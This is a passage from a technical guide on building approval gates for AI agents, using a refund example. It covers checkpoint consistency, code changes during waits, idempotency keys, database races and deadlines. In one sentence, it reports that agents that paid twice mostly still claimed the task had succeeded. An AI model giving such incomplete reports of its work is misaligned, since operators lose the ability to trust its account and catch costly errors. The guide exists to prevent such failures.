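LangGraph and CrewAI save all of their own state at the same moment, so it is consistent, but they do not save the files that most of these tasks depend on. Hermes and Cline save the files but do not keep them in sync with the conversation. Hermes restores the files from the chosen checkpoint but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. Cline lets the user restore files and task history separately.

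These rates do not predict how often an approval will go wrong. A parked run normally resumes from its latest checkpoint, while the researchers went back to a random one. Their tasks also depend on files far more than a refund does. Checkpoint schedules differed between the systems, and Wu and colleagues advise against ranking the systems by these results. The results still show that adding file copies to a saved conversation can replace one failure with another.

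The remedy is to save the workspace and the run state together. The program can stop changing files, copy the workspace, write the copy's identifier into the saved run state, and only then ask for approval. When it resumes, it loads that copy and does not continue if the copy is missing.

The meaning of a saved conversation can also change during the wait. In the same runs, Wu and colleagues counted 1,357 expressions whose meaning depends on when or where someone reads them, including "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178 times). If the agent wrote on Friday that the armchair was "currently out of stock", a process that resumes on Monday will treat Friday's stock level as current. Recording the date and the stock count in the notes avoids this.

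### When the software changes during the wait

Suppose the refund request goes out on Friday afternoon, and that evening the developers release a new version of the agent that renames the tool `refund` to `issue_refund`. When the team lead approves the saved call on Monday, the program fails with a visible error because it has no tool named `refund`. If the developers instead keep the name but change the amount from dollars to cents, the saved call runs without an error, and the customer receives five dollars instead of 500.

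Both faults can occur with a run object, because the saved text includes the names of the agent and the tool but not their definitions. OpenAI advises developers to store a version marker with the state if approvals may take a while. For JavaScript, it also recommends installing two versions of its software side by side and using the marker to send each saved run to the right one.

LangGraph applies the newest code to every run, including those that began under an older version. LangChain's *Backward compatibility* presents this as convenient, since bug fixes reach waiting runs immediately, but also lists the changes that break those runs. If a developer renames or removes the node where a run is waiting, LangGraph can't find where to resume. Removing a field from the state, or adding a required one, can also make an old checkpoint unusable. Changing the connections between existing nodes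 is safe because LangGraph doesn't save them.

Reordering steps can do worse damage. When a LangGraph node contains several interruptions or recorded tasks, LangGraph matches saved results to them by position. For example, a node might ask the team lead to approve the refund. If a developer inserts the question "Should the customer also get a 50-dollar voucher?" before the refund question during the wait, LangGraph treats the team lead's yes to the refund as the answer to the voucher question when the run resumes.

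Systems that compare commands with a history tend to stop instead. *Workflow Non-deterministic errors*, from the documentation of Cadence, the older system on which Temporal is based, describes a workflow waiting on a one-hour timer. If a developer deletes the line that sets the timer and restarts the process, the replay fails because the history contains a timer that the code no longer sets. For a payment, stopping is better than giving an answer to the wrong question, but recovery can waste money. In a tutorial, Temporal breaks a research agent with such a release and notes that resetting the run to a point before the change discards model calls that the developer has already paid for. The comparison also covers only the order and type of steps, so a changed unit in a payment step could pass unnoticed.

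A snapshot restores the old code along with everything else, so later changes to the agent's code can't break the resumed run. The payment service may still have changed in the meantime, and the snapshot also restores any security flaw that the developers fixed over the weekend.

### Pinning, version markers and draining

Pinning keeps each run on the code version it started with. According to Temporal's *Worker Versioning*, developers declare each workflow type as either "pinned" or "auto-upgrade". A pinned refund request from Friday resumes on Friday's code, which still contains the `refund` tool. But the shop has to keep the old version running. If it releases daily and lets requests wait three days, it may need three old versions alongside the current one. With waits of up to 90 days, it may need 90. Pinned runs also miss bug fixes, and pinning can't preserve a model that its provider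 has withdrawn.

A version marker lets one copy of the code handle old and new runs. The program has to record a version number when a run starts, because a run that has already passed that point will never receive one. The code then branches on the number. LangChain gives the example of a new policy check between two existing steps. New runs carry the number 2 and go through the check, while older runs skip it. Developers have to test each extra branch and eventually remove it. According to Temporal's *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New*, these branches make the code considerably harder to understand when workflows last for weeks or years.

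Because of the marker, the shop also has to decide which rules apply to a waiting request. If the new version requires two approvals for refunds above 400 dollars, the developers can keep Friday's request under the old rule or apply the new one. Both options work technically, so whoever is responsible for the refund policy should choose.

Draining means that the old version accepts no new runs but stays in service until its existing ones finish. Temporal labels such a version "draining" while pinned runs are still open on it and "drained" once they have all closed (*Sunset and garbage collection*). The slowest approver determines how long draining takes. If every request expires after three days, the old version can be shut down soon after the third day. Without an expiry, one unanswered request can keep it in service indefinitely. Temporal's *Roll out and pin Workflows* warns that moving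 the run to a newer pinned version only moves the problem to that version.

Temporal lets a very long workflow end and immediately start again with a fresh history. Its *Upgrade on Continue-as-New* describes how a pinned run can switch to new code when it restarts. A run that is waiting for an approval restarts this way only if the programmer has built a restart into the wait.

Before removing a node or renaming a tool, the developers should find out which runs are waiting on it. LangGraph has no built-in search index for this, but LangChain's hosting service can list all interrupted threads. Renaming a tool gradually is safer. The developers add `issue_refund`, keep `refund` working with its old units, and delete `refund` once no saved run refers to it. Temporal users can also test new code before a release by running it against the histories of earlier runs, which Temporal's *Develop code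 that durably executes* calls a replay test. The shop should include histories that stop at the approval gate, because the release will interrupt those runs.

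## Resuming without repeating completed work

Suppose the team lead has approved the refund and a new process has loaded the saved run. The process asks the payment service to refund 500 dollars, and the service pays. Then the server crashes before the process writes "refund paid" to the shop's database. The next process to load the run finds an approved refund with no payment on record, which is what it would also find if the server had crashed before the payment.

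### The gap between an effect and its record

Saving more often shortens this gap but can't close it, because the payment service moves the money in its own system and the shop saves the record in a separate database. The programmer can only choose which step comes first, and a crash can always happen between the two steps.

| Order | What a crash in between leaves | What the next process does | Result |
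|---|---|---|---|
| Record, then pay | A record of a payment that never happened | Skips the refund | The customer gets nothing |
| Pay, then record | A payment with no record | Pays again | The customer gets 1,000 dollars |

Engineers call the first order "at most once" and the second "at least once". The better choice depends on the effect. A duplicate chat message is only a nuisance, so the program may as well send the message first and record it afterwards. Neither order is safe for a 500-dollar refund, because the customer could go unpaid or the business could pay twice.

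The program can also write two records, "refund started" before the payment and "refund paid" after it. If only the first record exists after a crash, the next process has to check whether the money moved.

The gap is so short that testing will probably miss it. If each payment takes a second and the shop pays 200 refunds an hour, payments are in progress for about 200 of every 3,600 seconds, so about one crash in 18 would interrupt a payment. If the payment process crashed once a week, that would happen about three times a year.

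Replay has the same weakness. If the process stops before reporting that the payment went through, the history has no result for that step, and the software runs it again. Only changes to the shop's own database avoid this, because one transaction can save both the change and the record of it. A transaction can mark order 1182 as "refund under review" and record that step, but it can't include the payment to the customer.

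### Why code before the gate runs again

Some work repeats even when nothing crashes, because LangGraph restarts the approval node from its first line when the answer arrives. LangChain's *Interrupts* explains that the `interrupt()` function pauses the node by raising an exception. The exception ends the node's function and discards its place in the code, so LangGraph can only run the node again from the state it started with.

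The following node, adapted from LangChain's examples, sends its notification twice:

```python
def approval_node(state):
    send_chat("Refund 500 dollars on order 1182?")
    approved = interrupt("Waiting for the team lead")
    return {"approved": approved}
```

At noon, the second line sends the message and the third pauses the run. At ten past one, the team lead taps "yes". LangGraph runs the function again, so the second line sends the same message again. The third line now returns her answer and the run continues. Because the question arrives again just after she answered it, she may reasonably think her first answer was lost.

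LangChain advises developers to put effects after the interruption or in a node of their own, and to make sure that anything before the interruption can run twice without harm. Setting a customer's status to "pending approval" is harmless to repeat, for example, while adding a line to an audit log creates a duplicate. The notification can't come after the answer, so it needs its own node:

```python
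def notify_node(state):
    send_chat("Refund 500 dollars on order 1182?")
    return {}

def approval_node(state):
    approved = interrupt("Waiting for the team lead")
    return {"approved": approved}
```

When the answer arrives, LangGraph reruns only `approval_node`, which no longer sends anything. The application can instead send the message after the graph pauses, because LangGraph then returns the question to the caller. That way, the state is saved before anyone can answer.

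In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a question on LangChain's forum, a developer calls this extra node "ceremony forced by the runtime" and asks whether code in a node can detect that the node is resuming. The developer had found an internal flag that seems to show this, but LangGraph also sets it when retrying a failed node, so code that relied on it could skip a notification that was never sent.

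The restart also causes trouble in loops. Suppose the node keeps asking the team lead for an amount until she enters a valid one. Each resume repeats the earlier rounds. If she gets it right on the third try and the loop sends a message before each question, she receives nine messages instead of three. LangChain recommends asking once per run of the node and letting the graph return to the node if the answer is invalid.

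A more dangerous mistake is to wrap `interrupt()` in code that catches every exception. Programmers often do this so that a network error won't stop the program, but here the code also catches the exception that `interrupt()` raises to pause the run. The node then continues without an answer. If the next node pays refunds without checking for a recorded approval, the shop will pay a refund that no one approved.

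### Re-execution in five frameworks

A developer can avoid these repeats by reading the documentation, if the documentation is accurate. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested whether five agent frameworks behave as documented, using the versions current in mid-July 2026. Each test was a short program that used no language model and whose steps had countable effects. Khan interrupted, crashed or restored the program at a chosen point, then resumed it. Some crashes were errors raised inside the program, and in others the operating system killed the process.

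The tests count effects outside the framework because a framework's own state can look correct even after a step has run twice. In the tests with durable storage, each effect also adds a line to a separate database that the framework doesn't control.

| Framework | Documented behaviour | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Successful nodes do not run again | No completed work repeated after an approval, but repeated after a crash |
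| CrewAI 1.15.2, restoring a checkpoint | Completed work does not run again | Completed work repeated |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2, waiting inside a step | Code before the wait runs again | As documented |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Runs can stop and resume | Nothing repeated, but no resumption after a crash inside a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5, restoring saved state | Not compared | Nothing repeated |

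In LangGraph, "completed work" means nodes that finished before the pause. The node that paused for human input restarts from its first line, as in the example above.

In Khan's test, LangGraph reran a finished step after a crash even though it had already saved the step's result, so the gap between performing an action and recording it can't explain the repeat. Khan then killed the process after each of the five storage writes in a two-step run. Completed work ran again after each of the first four, and after the fifth the run was over. By contrast, when one of two parallel steps raised an error and the same process tried again, LangGraph kept the finished step's result. A team that tests recovery only by raising errors could therefore wrongly conclude that a server crash won't repeat a refund.

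According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run will "resume without re-running completed work", but in a test with two methods, the first ran again after a crash even though its checkpoint had been saved. CrewAI had rebuilt its state from the initial values, so the final count was the same as in a run without a crash, and only the external record showed two effects. If that method had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice while the agent's own data looked correct. Khan found the same behaviour in every release tested that offers this way of restoring a run.

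LlamaIndex warns developers to "make any preceding work safe to re-execute" when a step waits for an answer, and in Khan's test the step did run again from its start. When Khan instead asked the question in one step and received the answer in another, nothing ran twice. Separating the question and answer this way also prevents the second notification in LangGraph.

When a pydantic-graph run crashed inside a step, the framework's resume function failed to load the file the framework had written. No work is repeated, but the customer may never get the refund. A crash between steps did not cause this problem. The 2.x versions remove this way of saving runs.

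Khan found another fault in LangGraph that can spoil a resumed run. In one test, a step added an empty value to a field declared as a list of strings, and LangGraph 1.2.9 saved the invalid state without an error. When this happened in the last step, the problem went unnoticed until other code checked the data. When it happened in the middle of a run, an error appeared one step later, and LangGraph could no longer read the run's state after that. The shop's code should therefore check the proposed refund before saving it and again after loading it.

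Khan killed processes while a run was saved and waiting for approval, in the three frameworks that can save a run this way. In every case the question survived, the earlier effect did not repeat, and the approved effect ran once. Once a run is safely in storage, a long wait therefore adds little risk of repetition, and the risk is in the steps before and after the wait.

Khan ran the same kind of task on DBOS, a durable execution library, and DBOS passed every test. It took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to act on an answer, but that delay will rarely matter when a person has taken half an hour to respond. With both DBOS and Temporal, the developer still has to make sure that repeating a payment or other external action does no harm. Temporal, for example, guarantees that such a step runs at least once, so it may run again.

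These results need some caution because *Resume Means Resume* is a preprint by a single independent researcher. Khan had not yet released the tests and data, so other people can't easily check the results. Khan also distributes a free package that repairs some of the faults. The tests used database entries instead of real payments, and they show that a repeat can happen but not how often it does in use. Results can also depend on software versions. Khan withdrew an early finding against CrewAI because it disappeared once the exact versions of all the supporting software were pinned. LangChain's documentation already describes features that need LangGraph 1.2.12, so a team should repeat the crash test on the version it runs.

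### Idempotency keys

If the shop can't keep its record in step with the payment, the payment service can keep a record instead. This is the purpose of an idempotency key, which the agent's program also used to avoid asking the team lead the same question twice. For the refund, it works like this:

1. The program sends the refund with the key `run-77-step-2`.
2. The service finds no earlier request with this key. It stores the key and the details of the refund, pays 500 dollars and stores its response.
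3. The program crashes before it receives the response. After the restart, it sends the same request with the same key.
4. The service finds the key, checks that the details match, and returns the stored response without paying again.

The program no longer has to determine whether its first attempt succeeded. It can make the payment, record it afterwards, and repeat the request if the outcome is unclear.

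The key protects the shop only for as long as the service keeps it. According to *Advanced error handling* by Stripe, a payment company, the older version of its interface keeps keys for at least 24 hours and may then delete them, while the newer version has a 30-day window. Once a key is deleted, a request that reuses it can create a second payment. Suppose the team lead approves the refund at seven on Friday evening, the process dies a second later, and nobody restarts it until nine on Monday morning. The first attempt is then 62 hours old, and with the older version the shop can no longer rely on the key. Stripe advises developers to stop retrying after 24 hours, with either the old key or a new one, and to find out what happened first. The time is counted from the first attempt, so waiting for approval doesn't use up any of it.

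Several responses can mislead a program that handles them carelessly:

- If the program sends the same key with a different amount, Stripe returns an error. The program should not respond by creating a new key, because the first refund may have gone through.
- A 409 response can mean that the first request with this key is still running. The program should wait and try again with the same key, since a new one could start a second refund.
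- After a 500 response, Stripe may or may not have made the payment. Repeating the request with the same key only returns the stored error, so the program has to look up the refund to find out.

Stripe's libraries can create keys automatically, but these cover only retries within a single call. If a new process has to continue after a crash, the program must have created the key itself and saved it before the crash. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, a key can have up to 255 characters and should not contain personal data such as an email address.

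### Why checking first is not enough

Looking for the payment before trying again may seem simpler. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well this works with nine recent models and six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The services lost requests or responses, or acted late. Li compared the outcome of each of 25,930 runs with a full record of what the services had done.

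Checking whether an action had already been completed worked well when the service had acted and only its response was lost. In these cases, the strongest models, when instructed to do everything exactly once, found the completed action and repeated it only 0.5% of the time. Weaker models repeated it 18% of the time. But when the request was still on its way and the service acted on it later, the strongest models repeated the action in 56% of cases. They found no completed action when they checked, so they sent a second request, and both went through.

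Li proves that more careful checking can't solve this. Suppose a refund request times out. It may be lost, or it may still be in a queue and go through later. Until it goes through, every check returns the same result in both cases. If the program never retries and the request was lost, the customer gets no refund. Suppose instead that the program always retries within some time *T* after the timeout, and that new payments can take up to a time λ to appear in the service's list. If the delayed request goes through later than *T* + λ after the timeout, the program has already sent a second one, and the customer gets two refunds.

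If the service guarantees that a request either takes effect or fails within a time Δ, the program can wait for Δ + λ and then check whether the request took effect. If each is two minutes, the wait is four minutes. Few services publish such a limit, according to Li, and a guess can be badly wrong. In one series of tests, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, and even waiting an hour per run prevented fewer duplicates than using keys.

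When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted a key, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. With no other change, the models attached keys in 98% of runs. In all the remaining duplicates, a model had left the key out of its first attempt or changed it when retrying. When ordinary code attached the keys, 99% of runs did everything exactly once. Automatic retries without keys reduced the share of runs that did everything exactly once from 72% to 50%.

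In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so the shop can't rely on its support agent to mention that a customer has received 1,000 dollars.

### When the model writes the request again

Li's models could reuse their keys because the first attempt was still in the conversation, but after a restore it may be gone. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers 500 dollars to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number for the transfer, and the bank uses this number to recognise repeats. The transfer succeeds, but a faulty response from another service then crashes the agent, and the software restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it writes a new request with a new reference number, and the bank pays again because it doesn't recognise the request as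 a repeat.

In the experiment, all ten runs that went through a restore paid twice, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The bank's check worked as designed, but it treated the two payments as different transfers because the model had generated a new idempotency key after the restore. An idempotency key gives no protection in that case. The trial was small, with one model (Qwen3-32B) running in Claude Code and a simulated bank, and it didn't measure how often agents crash at such a moment.

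Ordinary software sends the same request on a retry because it builds the request from the same saved data, but a model writes the request again and may write it differently. The setting meant to make a model's choices repeatable doesn't reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text. Besides changing the reference number, the model might change the amount or describe the refund as a voucher.

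It makes a large difference whether the checkpoint was saved before or after the action. Khan also ran tests with real models, in which an agent built with OpenAI's software charged a customer once, and a new process then restored the saved session. None of the 80 runs, on two models, repeated the charge, because the session had been saved after the charge and the conversation showed that it had already happened. Zheng and colleagues' checkpoint was saved before the payment, as is always the case when a program crashes between a payment and the next checkpoint.

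Zheng and colleagues also collected user reports of side-effect problems in 12 agent products, including re-sent emails, charges repeated after a retry, and a tool that ran a second time after the user had approved it. They propose placing a program between the agent and its tools to record every irreversible action. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the recorded ones and return the earlier response if it found one with the same meaning. They have not built or tested this, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request. An approval gate can use a simpler method, because the program has the exact action before it runs.

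### Fixing the action before asking

The shop's program, which already saves the proposed refund before it asks, should save the key with it and never let the model write either of them again. The repair has three parts, which have to happen in this order:

1. Before asking, ordinary code fixes the arguments, creates the key and saves both.
2. After the yes, ordinary code carries out the saved action.
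3. If an earlier attempt may have gone through, the code asks the payment service about it before trying again.

In pseudocode:

```
before asking:
    action = refund, order 1182, 500 dollars
    key = new identifier
    save(action, key, status = "proposed")
    send_message(team_lead, action)

after the yes:
    load action, key, status, first_attempt
    if status is "paid":
        return the saved result
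    if status is "started":
        payment = look_up(key)
        if payment exists:
            save(payment, status = "paid")
            return payment
        if first_attempt was over 24 hours ago:
            ask a person to investigate
            stop
    else:
        save(status = "started", first_attempt = now)
    payment = pay(action, key)
    save(payment, status = "paid")
    return payment
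```

A crash can now come at any line after the yes:

- If the process dies before it writes "started", no request has gone out, and the next process simply begins.
- If it dies after writing "started" but before paying, the next process looks for a payment, finds none and sends the request for the first time.
- If it dies after paying but before writing "paid", the next process finds the payment and records it.
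- If the first request is still on its way, the lookup finds nothing and the next process sends the refund again. Both requests carry the same key, so the service pays only once.

The last case is the reason to use the key even after a lookup. The lookup is still useful because it works after the key has expired and finds payments that ended in an ambiguous error. It needs an identifier to search for, and Stripe recommends attaching the shop's own identifier to each payment as extra data. The key can serve as that identifier.

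The model is not involved between the approval and the payment. It receives the result afterwards, as with any other tool call. If it then proposes another refund for the same order, the program treats this as a new action with a new key, and the team lead has to approve it separately. She can spot a repeat more easily if the approval request shows that the customer has already received 500 dollars on this order.

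Some companies handle both the approval and the payment in a separate system, such as their accounting software. LangChain advises submitting the request to that system in one node and saving the identifier it returns before a second node pauses the run. When the run resumes, the program looks up the request by this identifier. If the request is still awaiting approval, the program pauses again without submitting another.

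The code above relies on only one process working on the refund at a time. Two answers that arrive together could start two processes. The key would prevent a second payment, but it wouldn't determine which answer applies.

### Services without keys or lookups

Many services offer only part of this protection. In Li's simulation, which imitates real services, most actions accept no key, the list of sent emails lags by two minutes, and one social network has no way to list earlier posts. The right response to an uncertain outcome therefore depends on what the service provides.

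| The service offers | What the program should do when the outcome is unknown |
|---|---|
| Keys and lookups | Look for the action, then try again with the same key if it isn't there |
| Keys only | Try again with the same key while the service still keeps it |
| Lookups only, with a known limit on delays | Wait until the limit has passed and results have had time to appear, look, then try again if nothing is there |
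| Lookups only, with no known limit | Look, and ask a person before trying again |
| Neither | Don't try again automatically. Ask a person, or report the outcome as uncertain |

It helps to check first whether repeating an action would do any harm. Setting an order's status to "closed" twice has the same result as setting it once. Li's simulated billing service treats refunds this way, and a real one may reject a second full refund because nothing remains to pay back. But the shop could still refund 200 of the 500 dollars twice, or issue two vouchers. Developers can sometimes rewrite an action so that it is safe to repeat, for example by setting a voucher's value to 50 dollars instead of adding 50 to it.

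Without keys or lookups, the program has to record "started" before it acts and stop if it finds that mark after a crash. A person may then be able to find out whether the action went through by checking the bank statement, calling the supplier or asking the customer. The message to that person should give the exact action, the time of the attempt and the error, and say that the outcome is unknown, because someone told that a payment failed is likely to pay again. In Li's simulation, the agent could refer such cases to an operator who saw the true record and replied after 15 minutes. A real colleague may need longer, so the run has to park again while it waits.

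Reversing a duplicate action afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing it. Li counts an action as repeated even if the agent later undoes it, because the customer has still paid twice until the charge is reversed. A duplicate refund is even harder to undo, since the shop would have to ask the customer to return the money.

None of this detects a duplicate refund that has already been paid, and neither the agent's report nor the framework's state reliably shows one. To find duplicates, the shop can compare the refunds the payment service has paid with the refunds team leads have approved each day. Two payments for one approval suggest a duplicate, and an approval with no payment suggests that a crash made the program skip the refund.

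## Recording one decision when answers are late, repeated or missing

The team lead may tap "yes" while a colleague taps "no", or her yes may arrive in the same second as the deadline. To settle which answer counts, the shop needs one record per approval request, in a database that all its processes share, and a rule that only one answer can decide each request.

### The approval record

| Field | In the refund example | Use |
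|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Question 71 | Matches an answer to one request |
| Run and step | Run 77, step 2 | Tells the program which run to resume |
| Exact action | Refund, order 1182, 500 dollars, key `run-77-step-2` | Gives the code the action to carry out |
| Approvers | Team leads on the support desk | Limits who may answer |
| Deadline | Monday, 5 p.m., with the time zone | Ends the wait |
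| Status | Pending | Determines what may happen next |
| Decision | Yes or no, with the person, time and reason | Keeps the answer after the status has changed |

The identifier also lets the software reject an answer to a request that it has no record of or has already closed, as Joshi (2026) points out in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*. The paper catalogues design decisions for the software around a language model, drawing mainly on one desktop product that Joshi built.

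The approver's name should come from a login. *RuralShield* (Ullah and Ahmed, 2026) describes a system that helps small healthcare providers respond to cyberattacks. It sends the approver signed links, and anyone who holds a link can decide. If someone forwards the message, a stranger could approve the action and the record wouldn't show who did. Opening the link only displays a form, and the decision counts once the person submits it. This prevents accidental approvals, because mail scanners and chat previews often open links automatically. If opening the link were enough to approve the refund, it could be paid before anyone had read the message.

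### States and allowed transitions

| From | To | Who or what makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Approved or rejected | An authorised approver |
| Pending | Expired | The job that enforces deadlines |
| Pending | Cancelled | The shop's software, for example when the customer withdraws the complaint |
| Approved | Executing | The process that is about to pay |
| Approved | Cancelled | An approver or the software, before the payment starts |
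| Executing | Done | The process that learns the outcome |

The software should refuse every other change. An expired request can't be approved late, so the shop has to create a new one. An executing request can't be cancelled, because the payment may already have gone out. "Done" means the outcome is known, even if it is a definite failure. "Executing" and "done" correspond to "started" and "paid" in the earlier payment code.

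Approving a payment and making it are separate events, so they need separate states. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for software that controls what agents may do, never lets human approval trigger an action directly. Approval changes the stored state, and the software then evaluates the action again, which allows a final check before the payment is made.

### How one answer wins

Three ordinary events can produce competing updates to question 71:

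- **A double click.** The team lead sees no response and taps "yes" again, and two processes each receive a yes.
- **A redelivered webhook.** When she taps the button, the chat platform sends the shop's server an HTTP request, known as a webhook. Many services send a webhook again if they receive no acknowledgement, so one tap can arrive twice.
- **A yes at the deadline.** Her answer arrives while another process is marking the request as expired.

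Code that first reads the status and then writes a new one can fail in all three cases. Here, process A handles her yes and process B handles the deadline:

| Step | Process A | Process B | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads "pending" | | Pending |
| 2 | | Reads "pending" | Pending |
| 3 | Writes "approved" | | Approved |
| 4 | | Writes "expired" | Expired |
| 5 | Pays 500 dollars | Tells the agent that nobody answered | Expired |

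The customer receives the money along with a message that the request has lapsed. The repair is to check and change the status in a single database command:

```sql
UPDATE approvals SET status = 'approved', decided_by = 'lead-4', decided_at = now()
WHERE id = 71 AND status = 'pending' AND deadline > now();
```

The database reports how many rows it changed. If it changed one, this answer decides the request. If it changed none, the request was no longer open, and the process must not act on its answer. The deadline job uses a matching command that writes "expired" only if the status is still pending and the deadline has passed. If the yes gets in just before the deadline, the trace becomes:

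| Step | Process A | Process B | Status afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes pending to approved (one row) | | Approved |
| 2 | | Tries to change pending to expired (no rows) | Approved |
| 3 | Continues towards the payment | Stops | Approved |

If process B had come first, process A would have changed no rows and the shop would have paid nothing. When two such commands reach PostgreSQL at the same time, one waits for the other and then rechecks its condition against the new status. Both commands use the database's clock, because the clocks on the shop's servers may differ by a few seconds.

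Engineers call this a compare-and-swap, and AI Tech Publishing's *How to Build Production‑Ready Agent HITL* recommends it for the same race between a reply and a timeout. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) builds the rule into a formal model of a government case. If the applicant sends medical information or asks for more time before the deadline, the model removes the expiry step. If the deadline passes first, it removes both of the applicant's options.

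Even when only one decision is recorded, two processes can both read "approved" and start to pay. To prevent this, each process first tries to change the row from approved to executing with a second conditional update, and pays only if its update changed the row. If that process crashes, another may take over after a set time, also through a conditional update. The first process may only be slow, so the new one still has to look up the payment and use the saved key.

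A crash can also occur after the database has stored the approval but before any process resumes the run. A job that runs every minute or so should look for approved requests that no process has picked up.

### Duplicate answers in LangGraph

An agent framework may not stop repeated answers from running an approved action twice. Khan, whose tests of resumed runs count effects outside the framework, had several processes answer the same parked LangGraph run at once. With two processes, the approved effect ran twice in 10 of 10 trials, on both SQLite and PostgreSQL databases. Neither process reported an error, and LangGraph's saved state showed only one outcome afterwards. When the two answers differed, each process acted on its own answer.

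When sixteen processes started together, the effect ran sixteen times in every trial on both databases. Across 400 trials with two to sixteen processes, it ran 2,628 times instead of 400.

The cause is the read-then-write pattern in the trace above. LangGraph loads the saved run, finds the question open and starts the gated step, but it doesn't durably record that an answer has used up the question until the step's round is over. To measure this window, Khan lengthened the gated step and spread four answers over longer periods. The table gives the average number of times the effect ran on SQLite; it should have run once.

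| Added length of the gated step | Four answers at once | Spread over 0.1 s | Over 0.5 s | Over 1 s | Over 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 seconds | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 seconds | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

If the refund step waits ten seconds for the payment service, a second tap during that time could start another payment. This can happen even when the processes run on different machines. With two machines far apart and a five-second step, the effect ran twice in all 10 trials, even though the answers arrived up to 1.9 seconds apart. A repeated answer did nothing once the run had finished, so a test that waits for the run to finish before sending the second answer would miss the fault.

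Khan fixed this with an atomic claim, in which each process tries to insert a row for the question into the shared database and a uniqueness rule lets only one succeed. In the first version, processes made the claim when LangGraph saved the answer. LangGraph does this in the background while the gated step runs, so the losing process received its error after the effect had already run. Khan then moved the claim to the moment LangGraph loads the saved run, and the effect ran exactly once in all 10 trials on each database and in every trial across two machines.

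This repair could use up a paused run's approval when a page merely displays the run, because LangGraph uses the same call to load a run for execution and for display. Khan's package therefore leaves the protection off by default. The shop can avoid the problem by making the conditional updates in its own approvals table before it calls LangGraph. Khan's trials forced the answers to overlap, so they don't show how often real approvers would cause a duplicate.

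### A second, different answer

Conflicting answers can also arrive at different times. Khan sent a yes to a saved LangGraph checkpoint, then used the checkpoint's identifier to send it a no. LangChain's documentation presents this as a way to branch from an earlier point in a run. LangGraph stored the no but never used it, so the second call returned the outcome of the yes. The same thing happened in all 80 test runs with two Claude models, and the approved tool ran a second time with the value from the first decision. A team lead who tried to change her yes to a no this way could cause a second refund.

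The behaviour is meant to give a repeated answer the same result as before. But a redelivered yes and a deliberate new decision can look identical when they arrive. Khan proves that no software can handle both correctly unless the message carries something that distinguishes them, such as a new request number.

With its own approvals table, the shop can keep the recorded decision when an approver answers again. The software shows her that decision whether she repeats her answer or changes it. To withdraw a yes, she uses a separate cancel command, which works until the payment starts. *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents, similarly accepts a retry with the same key but rejects a conflicting duplicate. It also refuses a used payment token, even if the token's signature is still valid.

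The agent can also cause repeats. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) tested 4,036 cases in which an agent proposed an equivalent action again. Some systems only marked each permission as used. They blocked the old permission but issued a new one for the same action, which then ran again. Two designs prevented this by tying equivalent proposals to one stored authorisation. The shop could get part of this protection by allowing only one open refund request per order, which would still permit later refunds.

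### Storing the deadline

If the deadline exists only as a timer in a program's memory, a restart deletes it. The request then stays pending until someone notices, or the new process starts the timer from zero. If the limit were three days and a software release restarted the program every day, the restarted timer would never fire.

The record should therefore store the deadline as a date and time, not as a duration such as "three days". A job that runs every minute can then expire all overdue requests, including any whose deadline passed while the servers were down. The job must also resume the run so the agent can handle the expiry. Durable timers, like the one in Temporal's approval pattern, do the same inside the workflow software.

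A server shutdown should not count as the user's answer. Joshi describes a request that was open during a restart. The process sent "cancel" on the user's behalf as it shut down, and the program treated this as a refusal.

The deadline should also account for working hours so that requests don't expire over a weekend. When the shop creates the record, it could allow eight hours of the approvers' working time and convert this to a date and time.

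### What silence should mean

| If nobody answers | Suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse | A valid refund lapses because the team lead was away |
| Remind | An approver who is available but missed the message | Reminders add to a queue that is already too long |
| Escalate | An approver who is absent | The next person lacks the authority or the background, or is busy too |
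| Proceed | Reversible actions for which delay costs more than a mistake | The action runs although nobody judged it |

For a refund, not paying is the safe outcome. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for software that controls agents' actions, recommends denying an approval request when its time runs out. If the software has deferred an action because it lacks information, denial must be the default, and the software may never allow the action on a timeout. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets each organisation choose between ending the action and keeping it on hold.

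Joshi takes the opposite view, that software should never answer a request automatically while the program is running, because a timeout that denies the action decides for the person. Of the five other products whose handling of waits Joshi saw, four waited indefinitely, though Joshi did not record their versions. An unlimited wait makes more sense on a desktop, where the user will return to the same screen, than in a shop where a customer expects a reply. A separate "expired" state partly meets Joshi's objection because it closes the request without recording that anyone refused.

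A system can send reminders and escalate requests before the final deadline. If waits are exponential with an average of 30 minutes and 200 requests arrive an hour, about 74 requests an hour would still be waiting after half an hour and trigger a reminder. Escalating after two hours would send about four an hour to a manager. Escalating after half an hour would send all 74, and the manager would soon have the same backlog. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, and that beyond a certain point more requests make a system less safe.

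AI Tech Publishing describes a reminder that resets the timer. If every reminder does this, the request never expires, so the final deadline should stay fixed. An escalation should keep the same record and add the new person to its approvers. If the team lead and her manager then both answer, the conditional update still accepts only one decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also allows escalation to an agent with more authority, but the shop's gate requires a human decision.

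### When delay itself does harm

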